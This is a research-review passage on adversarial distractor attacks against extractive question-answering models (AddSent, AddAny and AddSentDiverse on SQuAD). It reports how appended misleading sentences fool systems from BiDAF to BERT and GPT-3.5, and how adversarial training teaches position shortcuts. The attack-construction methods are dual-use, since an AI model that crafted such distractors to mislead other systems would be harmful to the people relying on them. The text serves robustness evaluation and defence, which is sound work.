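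In an analysis of 100 AddSent examples, distractors succeeded in two situations. In one, AddSent had changed a word that contributed little to the output. For example, "Super" had a low attribution in the question "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", and a distractor about what happened after "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the answer. In the other, the distractor supplied a question word that was missing from the paragraph. The paragraph for a question about the Panthers' hotel did not contain the word "hotel", and the distractor "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" misled the system.

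Mudrakarta and colleagues then checked 1,000 question-distractor pairs, using questions that QANet had originally answered correctly. The distractors fooled QANet in 508 cases. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution in the question failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. Word matching would predict a difference in this direction, but attribution is far from a complete explanation, since 37% of the distractors that lacked such a word still fooled QANet.

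They also edited some distractors that had failed. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool QANet until they changed "Bracco" back to "Melfi". A mayor is not a count, so the edited sentence still doesn't answer the question. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only one word changed. They give five examples, but in three they also moved the sentence to the front of the paragraph, so we can't separate the effect of the word from that of the position in those cases.

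### Overstability and oversensitivity

Image classifiers tend to fail in the opposite way, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. Noise too faint for a person to see can change the label they give a picture. A reading system shows overstability when it treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it were about Tesla in 1880, even though changing just the name and the year makes it a different event.

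One way to correct an oversensitive classifier is to train it to give the same output when its input changes slightly. The same training could make an overstable reading system worse if it taught the system that replacing one name in a sentence with a similar one leaves the meaning unchanged. An overstable system has to learn which small changes matter and become more responsive to them.

Overstability describes AddSent's effect better than AddAny's. AddSent's distractor is a meaningful statement that a system mistakes for a different one. An AddAny string such as "what 30 city 1880 what move city" has no meaning that a system could confuse with the right statement's. It changes the system's answer without changing the paragraph's meaning, which is closer to the oversensitivity of image classifiers.

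### Distractors chosen for another system

If AddSent exploits a weakness that systems share, distractors chosen to fool one system should also fool others. Jia and Liang tested this by running each of their four main systems on the examples that AddSent and AddAny produced for the other three. The F1 scores, averaged over the four systems, were as follows.

| Examples | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|
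| Chosen for the system being tested | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| Chosen for one of the other three systems | 36.1 | 51.0 |

The four systems averaged 75.7 on the original paragraphs. AddSent examples chosen for another system therefore caused about 89% of the full drop, while AddAny examples chosen the same way caused only about 36%.

Part of AddSent's result follows from its design, because it chooses among at most five versions of the same sentence, and a system gets much the same distractor whichever one it picks. AddOneSent is a fairer baseline because it picks a version at random. The four systems averaged 43.4 on it. That average fell by 12 points when the version used was the worst one for the system being tested, and by 7 when it was the worst one for another system. Wordings that are difficult for one system therefore tend to be difficult for others.

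AddAny's strings are much more specific to one system. The strings found for the single BiDAF model left the BiDAF ensemble with an F1 of 46.4, although the ensemble consists of copies of the same design. The strings found for the ensemble transferred better, leaving the single model with an F1 of 25.0. A string probably has to work on several copies to fool an ensemble, which would make it more likely to work on another model of the same type.

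Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo repeated the comparison with newer models in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020). BERT-Large had an exact match score of 82.5 on the original questions and between 68.8 and 73.8 when AddAny strings made for the four 2017 systems were added. A search aimed at BERT itself could find strings that lower its score further, so these results don't show that BERT resists AddAny.

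The effect of choosing AddSent's most damaging distractors for a particular model carried over less from the 2017 systems to BERT-Large than it had between the 2017 systems. BERT-Large had an exact match score of 64.6 on AddOneSent, about 62 on versions chosen for the 2017 systems, and 55.9 on versions chosen for BERT-Large itself. The distractors still misled the newer model, but the wording that hurt it most was often different from the wording that had hurt the older systems most. A saved set of worst versions will therefore make a new model look more robust than a fresh run of AddSent would.

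### Pretrained models

Pretraining could plausibly have removed the weakness, since ordinary text contains plenty of evidence that similar names refer to different people. But models are still fine-tuned on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, where the sentence that best matches the question usually contains the answer.

*QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) reported an F1 of 51.0 on AddSent for BERT-base, the smaller standard BERT model, taking the best of at least three training runs. Miller and colleagues tested models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, including SpanBERT and XLNet, two pretrained encoders that followed BERT. All AddSent scores in the table cover the full set of sampled questions and use the version of each question on which the tested model does worst.

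| Model | Tested by | Measure | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Yeh and Chen | F1 | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-Large | Miller and colleagues | F1 | 92.7 | 61.3 | 71.1 |
| SpanBERT | Miller and colleagues | F1 | 94.6 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| XLNet | Miller and colleagues | F1 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| BERT-Large | Aspillaga and colleagues | Exact match | 82.5 | 55.9 | 64.6 |
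| RoBERTa-Large | Aspillaga and colleagues | Exact match | 85.8 | 61.5 | 70.3 |
| XLNet-Large | Aspillaga and colleagues | Exact match | 85.2 | 61.6 | 67.7 |

The SQuAD scores from Miller and colleagues come from the hidden test set, so they cover different questions from the AddSent scores. Their AddSent scores can be compared directly with those from 2017, because they match Jia and Liang's for several of the original systems, including 27.3 for the single Match-LSTM model.

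Pretrained models lose less than the 2017 systems did, but still lose a lot. BERT-Large scores 61.3 on AddSent, which is 27 points above the single BiDAF model but 31 points below its own SQuAD score. Miller and colleagues' results allow a comparison closer to a test of pretraining alone, since they include BiDAF with self-attention both with and without ELMo, an earlier method that supplies pretrained word representations. ELMo raised the SQuAD score by about 5 points and the AddSent score by about 8, roughly what the trend across all their models would predict.

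Models with almost the same SQuAD score can differ a lot on AddSent. Two XLNet submissions scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD, but 76.5 and 68.9 on AddSent. The XLNet model in the table's fourth row had an exact match score of 71.2 on AddSent, nearly ten points above the one that Aspillaga and colleagues fine-tuned. Among the models that Miller and colleagues tested, SQuAD scores account for 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, but 99% of the variation in scores on a new set of ordinary Wikipedia questions. Robustness to distractors therefore depends partly on details of the model or its training that a SQuAD score doesn't reflect.

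The best of these models scored 77.2 on AddSent, which seems close to the human score of 79.5. On AddOneSent, the fairer comparison, it scored 84.5, while people scored 89.2.

A later result may not close even that gap, though it appears to. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports an F1 of 89.1 on AddOneSent for DeBERTa-large, another pretrained encoder. It also reports 65.7 for BERT-base on AddSent, almost 15 points more than Yeh and Chen found, which suggests that both figures are averages over the whole file, including the unaltered items. If so, and if DeBERTa scores about 94 on unaltered paragraphs, its F1 is about 83 on the altered items and 85 per question, about the same as the best XLNet model's and still below people's.

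Larger models are usually more robust. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports exact-match scores on AddSent of 54.0 for ELECTRA-small and 68.9 for ELECTRA-base. Letting a model decline to answer doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (Maharana and Bansal, 2020) reports that one distractor at a random position lowered the F1 of RoBERTa-base from 81.2 to 65.5, even though the model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions.

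Pretrained models can also be confident even when a distractor misleads them. Aspillaga and colleagues describe a question about which company took over Edison Machine Works, with a distractor in which "Stark Industries" took over a different business. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa all answered "Stark Industries", and RoBERTa assigned that answer a probability of 99.9%. Across many AddSent questions, Chen and Durrett found that BERT's most confident answers were very often wrong. They suggest that BERT may be most confident when a distractor closely resembles the question, as a system relying on word overlap would be.

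In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) compared the large language model GPT-3.5 with fine-tuned models on about 9,300 SQuAD questions. They used TextFlint, a toolkit that alters test data automatically, to add distractors with AddSentDiverse, a more varied relative of AddSent. BERT's F1 fell from 87.1 to 32.5 and DeBERTa's from 93.7 to 46.4. GPT-3.5, which had only three worked examples in its prompt, fell from 89.6 to 68.0. All three scores cover only altered items, with one altered version per question. Automatic generation may have produced some invalid items, which would exaggerate the drops.

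GPT-3.5 lost less than half as much as either fine-tuned model, though its original score was lower than DeBERTa's. This is possibly because it had not been fine-tuned on thousands of SQuAD paragraphs in which word matching works, but it also differs from the other two in size and in most of its training, so the comparison can't identify the cause. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that longer distractors still hurt GPT-3.5's successor, GPT-4, which lost 14 F1 points when four plausible but irrelevant paragraphs accompanied questions that required combining several facts.

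## What a model learns when it is trained on AddSent distractors

If models fail on AddSent because ordinary SQuAD paragraphs contain few misleading sentences, training them on paragraphs with distractors might fix the problem. Jia and Liang tried this with the single BiDAF model. For each training question, they appended an uncorrected distractor to a copy of the paragraph. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered paragraphs, and another on the original paragraphs alone.

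At first, training on distractors seemed to work. The model trained on them scored an F1 of 70.4 on AddSent, about twice the 34.8 of the model trained without them, and it lost less than a point on ordinary questions.

### AddSentMod and the two surface cues

Jia and Liang then tested both models on a variant called AddSentMod. It creates distractors from the question the same way as AddSent, but puts them at the beginning of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers. For example, the fake answer to a question about a person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should affect a model that has learned to detect when a sentence is about the wrong person or year.

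| Test | F1, trained on original paragraphs | F1, trained on original and altered paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on AddSent's distractors raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod. Without that training, the model scored almost the same on both tests, so AddSentMod is harder only for the model trained on the distractors.

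Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The distractor's position and the repeated fake answers were surface cues that the training data made reliable. The last sentence of an altered paragraph never contained the correct answer. With only 26 fake answers for over 87,000 training questions, each one appeared in more than 3,000 paragraphs on average. A model can reject "Jeff Dean" every time with almost no loss of accuracy, since that is rarely the correct answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph.

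A third regularity was that many of the uncorrected distractors were ungrammatical. The model probably did not rely on this, because crowdworkers had corrected the distractors in the AddSent test, and a model that had only learned to reject bad grammar would have gained little there.

### Why the rule is narrower than "never answer from the last sentence"

The retrained model must still sometimes answer from the last sentence, because ordinary SQuAD answers are often there. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, counted where the answers to the 87,599 training questions appear. They found 28,263 in the first sentence, 20,593 in the second, 15,567 in the third, 10,379 in the fourth and 12,610 in the fifth or later.

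These counts go by position from the start of the paragraph, so they don't directly show how many answers are in last sentences. But paragraphs average only about five sentences, so many of the 12,610 answers are probably in last sentences, and shorter paragraphs add more. If 15% of all answers are there, a model that never answered from the last sentence would score close to zero on those questions and lose about 11 points of F1 overall. The retrained BiDAF lost 0.7 points. Even if avoiding the last sentence caused that entire loss, it would have spoiled only about 1% of the answers.

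About half of the training paragraphs were unaltered, with the answer in the last sentence as often as usual, so ignoring every last sentence would have increased the loss on them. The model had to learn some feature that distinguishes an appended distractor from an ordinary last sentence.

A model could learn to recognize the distractor from several features. The distractor contains a fake answer from the list, and it often mentions a name that appears nowhere else in the paragraph, such as "Tadakatsu" in the paragraph about Tesla. Adding it also tends to leave two sentences that resemble the question, and the later one is always wrong. A model could therefore learn to answer from the earlier of two matching sentences. This would rarely affect its answers on ordinary paragraphs if, as seems likely, most have only one sentence that closely resembles the question.

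That last rule would fail completely on AddSentMod, where the distractor comes before the correct answer. A model that relied only on this rule would do worse there than a model without distractor training. The retrained BiDAF did slightly better than the model without that training, so it had learned at least a little that doesn't depend on order.

### Separating position from the fake answers

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so it can't show which change mattered more. Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF, with self-attention and ELMo, on data in which 20% of the examples had AddSent distractors. Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, they tested the model on AddSentPrepend, which only moves the distractor to the front, and AddSentRandom,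 which puts it in a random place. All four tests use worst-version scoring.

| Test | F1, trained on SQuAD only | F1, trained with AddSent distractors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 84.65 | 83.76 | −0.89 |
| AddSent | 42.45 | 79.55 | 37.10 |
| AddSentRandom | 40.48 | 59.03 | 18.55 |
| AddSentPrepend | 41.46 | 51.96 | 10.50 |
| AddSentMod | 41.96 | 46.85 | 4.89 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained on distractors by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The same changes shifted the score of the model trained only on SQuAD by at most a point. The distractor's position therefore accounts for most of the failure. Training on distractors still raises the score on AddSentMod by 4.9 points, the same gain Jia and Liang found with their simpler model and a larger share of altered paragraphs.

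The split into 28 and 5 points depends on the order of the changes. Wang and Bansal didn't test new fake answers at the end of the paragraph, where the position cue would still have helped the model, so the drop there may be different. But a second experiment also suggests that the fake answers matter less than position. They trained a model on distractors in random places, which left it no useful position cue to learn, but kept the fixed list of fake answers. When the fake answers changed, its F1 fell by only 3.7 points, from 77.4 on AddSentPrepend to 73.7 on AddSentMod.

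The result on AddSentRandom suggests that the trained model handled distractors poorly almost everywhere except at the end of the paragraph. A five-sentence paragraph has six places for a distractor, including the end. If the sixth of the questions with distractors at the end scored 79.55, the others averaged about 55, not far above the 51.96 for distractors at the start. This estimate is rough because each question is scored on its worst version, and a question may have several versions with distractors in different places. In 77% of its errors on this test, the model still answered from the distractor.

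Wang and Bansal also trained one model, InsFirst, with the distractor always at the start of the paragraph, and another, InsLast, with it always at the end.

| Model | AddSent (distractor last) | AddSentPrepend (distractor first) |
|---|---|---|
| InsFirst | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| InsLast | 79.54 | 51.96 |

Each model scored almost 80 when the distractor was where it had been in training, and much less when it was at the other end of the paragraph. So the failure is not limited to distractors in front, as it might be if a misleading topic sentence were especially hard to reject.

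InsFirst lost 20 points when the distractor moved, while InsLast lost 28. This may be because about a third of ordinary SQuAD answers are in the first sentence. A model trained with distractors at the start would miss many of these answers if it ignored the first sentence, so training pushes it more toward recognizing distractors by their content. Answers are in the last sentence less often, so a model trained with distractors at the end can rely more on position.

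According to the description of the experiment, these models differed only in the distractor's position, and the fake answers came from the varied set that Wang and Bansal used for their own training method, AddSentDiverse. If so, InsLast failed on distractors at the front even though it had no fixed list of fake answers to learn. But its two scores nearly match those of the AddSent-trained model (79.54 against 79.55, and 51.96 for both), so the two rows may describe the same model. InsFirst is better evidence for the effect of position because its results clearly come from a separate model.

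### Predicting the effect of a position

Wang and Bansal proposed a way to predict these failures from the training data alone. Let $n$ be the number of sentences in a paragraph, including the distractor. Let $X$ be the distractor's position counted from the front, starting at 1, and $Y$ its position counted from the back, with the last sentence at 0. Their model processes text in both directions, so they assume that it can learn how often distractors occur at each distance from either end. For sentence $a$, they add the two frequencies:

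$$\text{score}(a) = P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a)$$

A high score means that distractors were common in that sentence's position during training, so the model should tend to reject the sentence. If all sentences have similar scores, position gives the model no basis for choosing between them.

The frequencies come from training paragraphs of every length, so an example needs a distribution of lengths. Suppose that, counting the distractor, 5% of the training paragraphs have three sentences, 20% have four, 25% have five, 20% have six and 30% have eight. The average is 5.8 sentences. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of six for real paragraphs with an AddSent distractor.

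Now take a test paragraph with $n = 5$. If every training distractor was at the end, then $P(Y = 0) = 1$. The distractor was the fifth sentence in the quarter of training paragraphs that had exactly five sentences, so $P(X = 5) = 0.25$ and the last sentence of the test paragraph scores $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The fourth sentence scores 0.20, because the distractor was the fourth and last sentence in a fifth of the training paragraphs. The first sentence scores 0.

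With random placement, a distractor in a paragraph of $m$ sentences has a chance of $1/m$ of being in any given place. For the first sentence,

$$P(X = 1) = \frac{0.05}{3} + \frac{0.20}{4} + \frac{0.25}{5} + \frac{0.20}{6} + \frac{0.30}{8} \approx 0.19$$

The other term, $P(Y = 4)$, requires four sentences after the distractor, so only paragraphs of at least five sentences contribute:

$$P(Y = 4) = \frac{0.25}{5} + \frac{0.20}{6} + \frac{0.30}{8} \approx 0.12$$

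The first sentence scores 0.31, and by symmetry so does the last. The following table gives the scores for all five sentences, along with two other placements that Wang and Bansal tested. InsFront-3 makes the distractor the third sentence, and InsFront-6 makes it the sixth. The calculation for InsFront-6 assumes the distractor goes at the end if the paragraph is too short.

| Sentence | Always last | Random | InsFront-3 | InsFront-6 |
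|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total before rounding | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.50 |

This quantity, which Wang and Bansal call a probability, is better understood as a heuristic for comparing positions. It isn't a probability because the totals are greater than 1, and one sentence can score more than 1 by itself. For a five-sentence paragraph, the true probability that the last sentence is the distractor would be 1 if distractors were always last and 0.2 if they were placed at random. Wang and Bansal also don't derive the addition of the two terms from how the model works.

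Two testable predictions nevertheless followed from it, and both were correct. Under InsFront-3, the last sentence scores only slightly more than the first, so the model should do slightly better on distractors at the end than on distractors at the front. Under InsFront-6, the model should do much better on distractors at the end, because the sixth sentence is often the last one or close to it.

| Training position | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | Difference |
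|---|---|---|---|
| Third sentence (InsFront-3) | 75.47 | 72.79 | 2.7 |
| Sixth sentence (InsFront-6) | 77.73 | 64.42 | 13.3 |
| Last sentence (InsLast) | 79.54 | 51.96 | 27.6 |

The score orders the differences correctly but doesn't predict how well a model does on either test. In all three cases, the first sentence scores 0 because no training distractor was there, yet F1 on distractors placed in front ranges from 52 to 73. The InsFront-3 model could reject most distractors where it had never seen one, so it must have learned something about their content.

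So a model trained with distractors in one fixed position doesn't always fail when they appear elsewhere. The end of a paragraph may be especially easy to detect because nothing follows it, whereas the third sentence looks much like the sentences around it. If a position is hard to recognise, the model may have to learn more from the distractor sentence itself. Wang and Bansal did not test this explanation.

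### Why models learn position so easily

Extractive models seem especially prone to learning position because their training targets are the positions of the answer's first and last words. If answers are usually in one part of the paragraph, the model can reduce its loss by raising the scores of all the words there, whatever the question is.

Ko and colleagues showed how strongly models can learn to rely on the answer's position, even without distractors. They trained models only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions with answers in the first sentence, and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. The last two columns of the table split the results of the models trained on first-sentence answers according to where the answer is in the test paragraph.

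| Model | F1, random sample | F1, first-sentence answers only | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 72.91 | 4.34 |
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 85.81 | 12.12 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 87.24 | 16.77 |

The models with restricted training still did well when the answer was in the first sentence, so they had learned to find an answer there. They failed almost completely when it was anywhere else. Pretraining reduced the problem only slightly. XLNet did best, possibly because it encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions.

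Either of two changes to the training paragraphs recovered most of BERT's score. Deleting everything after the first sentence raised its F1 from 37.48 to 81.18, and shuffling the sentences raised it to 81.90. Shuffling works because it makes position uninformative. Deletion worked even though the answer was still always in the first sentence, because the model no longer saw later sentences during training and so couldn't learn to reject them. Much of the original failure therefore came from training on thousands of examples in which the later sentences never contained the answer. A model trained on paragraphs with an appended distractor sees the same kind of evidence about the last sentence.

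Ko and colleagues also recovered the score without changing the paragraphs. During training, they combined the model's predictions with a fixed prediction based only on how often answers occurred at each sentence position. Because the fixed prediction already supplied the position information, the model could reduce its loss further only by learning something else. They removed the fixed prediction before testing. BERT reached an F1 of 81.64 when the weight of the fixed prediction was adjusted automatically for each example. The restricted training set therefore contained enough information to learn the task, but ordinary training led the model to use position instead.

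Models also learn position more easily than word matching, the habit that distractor training is meant to correct. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, selected training questions on which three shortcuts all gave the correct answer. For each question, the answer was in the first sentence, that sentence shared the longest sequence of words with the question, and the paragraph contained only one name or number of the right type. They then tested BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which only one shortcut worked.

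On SQuAD and Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from Google users, the models did best on questions where only the position shortcut worked. Their scores on those questions rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps. The researchers also estimated how much information a model needs to learn a dataset in which only one shortcut works. The position shortcut required the least information in three of the four comparisons, but for RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching required less.

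Adding training examples that contradict a shortcut can remove the shortcut, but this may take many examples. With 5,000 training questions, BERT did equally well on answers inside and outside the first sentence when about 70% of the training answers were outside it. In the full SQuAD training set the share is 68%, and Ko and colleagues found that BERT trained on all of it scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest. Shinoda and colleagues found no such balance for word matching. At almost every proportion they tried, the model did better on questions that word matching could solve.

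These results help explain what happened to the retrained BiDAF. In each altered paragraph, the sentence that closely resembles the question is wrong, which should discourage word matching. But that sentence is also always last, so learning its position is an easier way to reduce the loss. If a model learns this position cue first, its loss on the altered paragraphs is already low, and further training does less to discourage word matching. The comparison is not exact, because Shinoda and colleagues studied a cue to the answer's position, while the cue in AddSent training only rules out one position.

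### One distractor or several

Varying the number of distractors is another way to test what a model has learned. In *Power in Numbers*, Ariel Marcus trained ELECTRA-small on SQuAD paragraphs with one to five distractors at the end. Every paragraph in a given training set had the same number, so these sets apparently contained no unaltered paragraphs. Unaltered paragraphs had kept Jia and Liang's model from learning a blanket rule never to answer from the last sentence. Without them, a model can follow that rule without making more errors in training.

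Because GPT-3.5 wrote these distractors, the model had no fixed list of fake answers to memorise. Without distractor training, the model's F1 was 83.9 on ordinary paragraphs and 29.3 when one distractor was added at the end. The table shows the results of training on one distractor, or on four or five.

| Distractors in the test paragraph | Trained on one | Trained on four or five |
|---|---|---|
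| One at the end | 84.2 | Above 75 |
| Two at the end | 34.4 | Above 75 |
| One at the front | 24.1 | Below 40 |
| Two to five at the front | At most 26 | Above 70 |

After training on paragraphs with one distractor, the model scored 84.2 when a single distractor came at the end, about the same as it had scored on ordinary paragraphs before this training. Adding a second distractor reduced the score to 34.4, although the model had trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences. A model that simply discarded the last sentence would produce these results, because with two distractors it would discard one and take its answer from the other.

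When distractors came at the front of the paragraph, this model did worse than the one trained without distractors, regardless of the number of distractors. Jia and Liang's model and Wang and Bansal's had both improved slightly on such tests. The difference may be because this model's training data had no unaltered paragraphs. A model that ignores the last sentence misses any correct answer there and is still vulnerable to a distractor at the front. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

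Some of these distractors were poor. Marcus examined 100 errors made by the model trained without distractors, and in 29 of them the distractor had kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are like compared with other systems, and the distractor answered it, absurdly, by comparing those same committees to elephants in the African savannah. Such items may exaggerate the original drop from 83.9 to 29.3. They probably don't explain the fall from 84.2 to 24.1 when one distractor moved from the end to the front, since both tests use the same kind of sentence.

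Models trained on four or five distractors did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end, and above 70 with two to five at the front, where they had never seen any during training. Marcus took this as evidence that the models were not just overfitting. But they scored below 40 with a single distractor at the front, which should be an easier test than five, and Marcus could not explain why.

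One possible explanation is that these models learned two surface cues. The first, as before, is position at the end of the paragraph. The second is repetition. A training paragraph with four or five distractors contains several closely similar sentences, none of them correct, so a model could learn to reject any sentence that has near-copies in the paragraph. A model that learned both cues would reject one distractor at the end because of its position, and several at the front because they resemble one another. A single distractor at the front has neither feature, and only this arrangement misled the models badly.

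This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would put several unrelated distractors at the front, each based on a different question. If the models were relying on repetition, their scores should fall well below 70.

### Interpreting a high score after training

Jia described the difficulty in a 2020 thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*. Developers who know in advance how a test generates its distractors can easily get a high score by training on similar ones, but their models don't generalise to distractors that are slightly different or placed elsewhere. If developers know nothing about the test, it is unclear what they should do beyond improving accuracy on SQuAD in general, because so many distractors are possible.

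Jia saw a similar pattern in SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers were told to write unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones. Many of these questions are like those AddSent produces in its first step. They were difficult for models at first, but much less so for models trained on similar questions.

A recent study shows why testing with moved distractors also matters. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh fine-tuned ELECTRA-base on a mixture of ordinary and AddSent examples, which raised its exact match score on AddSent from 68.9 to 88.4. They then added a second training objective that rewards the model for scoring the correct name, date or place above others of the same type in the paragraph. This raised the AddSent score to 89.9, within a point of the 90.7 on ordinary SQuAD questions.

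They describe this as near-parity between ordinary and adversarial performance. But they tested robustness only on AddSent, as they acknowledge, and did not move the distractors or change the fake answers. On AddSent, the retrained BiDAF also came within five points of its ordinary score, but it fell to 39.2 on AddSentMod. The second training objective could plausibly teach a model something more general, since it compares the correct answer with names throughout the paragraph. But it added only 1.5 points, after the mixture of examples had added 19.5.

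The training data may also have included the test questions. The training mixture contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number of questions in the SQuAD development set. If those are the same questions, the model trained on the answers to both of its tests, because AddSent takes its questions from that set. This would also explain why its ordinary exact match score rose from 85.5 to 90.0 with the first mixture, whereas distractor training had slightly lowered the ordinary scores of Jia and Liang's model and Wang and Bansal's.

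The study started with 1,779 AddSent examples for training, almost exactly half of the 3,560 items in the public file. If the study split that file item by item, rewordings of the same distractor, with the same question and correct answer, would appear in both training and testing. Keeping all versions of a question on one side of the split would prevent this. The model could also be tested on questions from Wikipedia articles it had not trained on, with the distractor first in half of the paragraphs. Together, these changes would show how much of the 89.9 score depends on familiar questions and how much on the distractor's familiar position.

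## Training on more varied distractors

A model can learn to reject distractors by their position or their fake answers only if these are predictable. Wang and Bansal therefore vary both in AddSentDiverse, the training procedure they present in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. It rewrites questions as AddSent does, but puts the distractor in a random place and draws its fake answer from the whole dataset.

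### How AddSentDiverse works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Alter the question as AddSent does.
2. Sort all the correct answers in the SQuAD training set by type, such as person or place. Pick one at random that has the same type as the correct answer but differs from it.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using AddSent's rules.
4. Insert the statement at a random point in the paragraph.
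5. Add a random selection of these altered examples to the original training data, so that they make up 20% of the total.

SQuAD has 87,599 training questions, so the last step adds about 21,900 altered examples.

Placing the distractor at random removes the position cue. AddSent always puts its distractor at the end of the paragraph. With random placement, an answer in the last sentence of a five-sentence paragraph stays in the last sentence five times out of six. The rule of answering from the earlier of two similar sentences also stops working, because either can come first.

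Sampling the fake answers removes the other cue. Each fake answer is now also the correct answer to at least one training question, so a model that always rejected it would get that question wrong. With AddSent, a model could always reject the fake answer "Jeff Dean" without making such an error.

Other regularities remain. The distractor still resembles the question, follows one of about 50 sentence patterns, and tends to mention a name that appears nowhere else in the paragraph. Many of the training distractors are probably also ungrammatical, since paying crowdworkers to correct over 20,000 of them would be expensive.

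### Results on the four altered test sets

Wang and Bansal trained the same model (BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo) on either AddSent or AddSentDiverse distractors. When trained on SQuAD alone, the model scored between 40 and 43 on all four altered sets.

| Test | F1, trained with AddSent | F1, trained with AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 79.55 | 76.95 |
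| AddSentPrepend (distractor first) | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| AddSentRandom (random place) | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (first, new fake answers) | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The four altered scores in the last column are within 1.5 points of one another, so the model no longer depends on where the distractor is or which fake answer it contains. Altered examples made up 20% of both training sets, so the improvement comes from their variety, not their number.

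The model trained on more varied distractors scored slightly lower on AddSent itself, as we should expect if the other model got some of its 79.55 from the distractor's position. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh saw a similar loss when they added four new types of distractor, including negated statements and misleading numbers, to ELECTRA-base's training data. The model's exact match score on AddSent fell from 88.4 to 86.1. They concluded that the extra types had diluted the training, but their only robustness test was AddSent, which favors models trained on its own distractors. The extra types could have helped on tests they didn't run.

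Wang and Bansal also varied one change at a time to see what each contributed. A model trained with distractors always in the middle of the paragraph (InsMid) scored 74.7 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddSentPrepend. With random placement (InsRandom), the scores were 76.3 and 77.4. InsMid training favored neither end of the paragraph, but the model did worse at both. This follows from Wang and Bansal's argument about position, since the model had seen few or no distractors at either end during training and was therefore less inclined to reject a sentence there.

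These differences are small but probably not just noise. By its description, InsRandom uses the same procedure as the AddSentDiverse model in the table, and their scores differ by at most 0.6 points on these tests. That is roughly how much scores vary between training runs, and InsMid's deficits of 1.6 and 3.1 points are larger.

Changing the fake answers lowered the model's score by 3.7 points when training used random placement but fixed fake answers, and by 0.4 points when training also sampled the fake answers. Random placement therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and sampling the fake answers removes most of the remaining drop. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) adopted both changes for questions that require facts from several documents.

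### Synonym and antonym features

After this training, the model was still 6.5 points worse on AddSent than on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal suspected the model's input was part of the problem. Opposites such as "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts, so their word vectors are similar.

They gave the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word. For a word in the paragraph, one input is on if the question contains a synonym of it, and the other is on if the question contains an antonym, according to WordNet. Words in the question get the same two inputs, based on the paragraph. In the ABC example, the antonym input would be on for "foreign" in the distractor and for "domestic" in the question.

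| Training | Features | Original questions | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| SQuAD only | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Wang and Bansal conclude that the features improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training. They argue that ordinary SQuAD paragraphs contain too few sentences in which an antonym marks a wrong answer for the model to learn what the features mean. This explanation is plausible, but the AddSent scores don't support the conclusion, since the features added 2.2 points without adversarial training and 2.0 with it. Both gains are within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for a test of 1,000 questions.

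The two kinds of training differed on ordinary questions, where the features made no difference to the model trained on SQuAD alone but added one point to the score of the model trained on distractors. That recovered nearly all it had lost through adversarial training. This result is more reliable because the ordinary test has over 10,000 questions. Perhaps the model trained on distractors without the features rejected any sentence that looked like a distractor, and adding the antonym input made it more selective.

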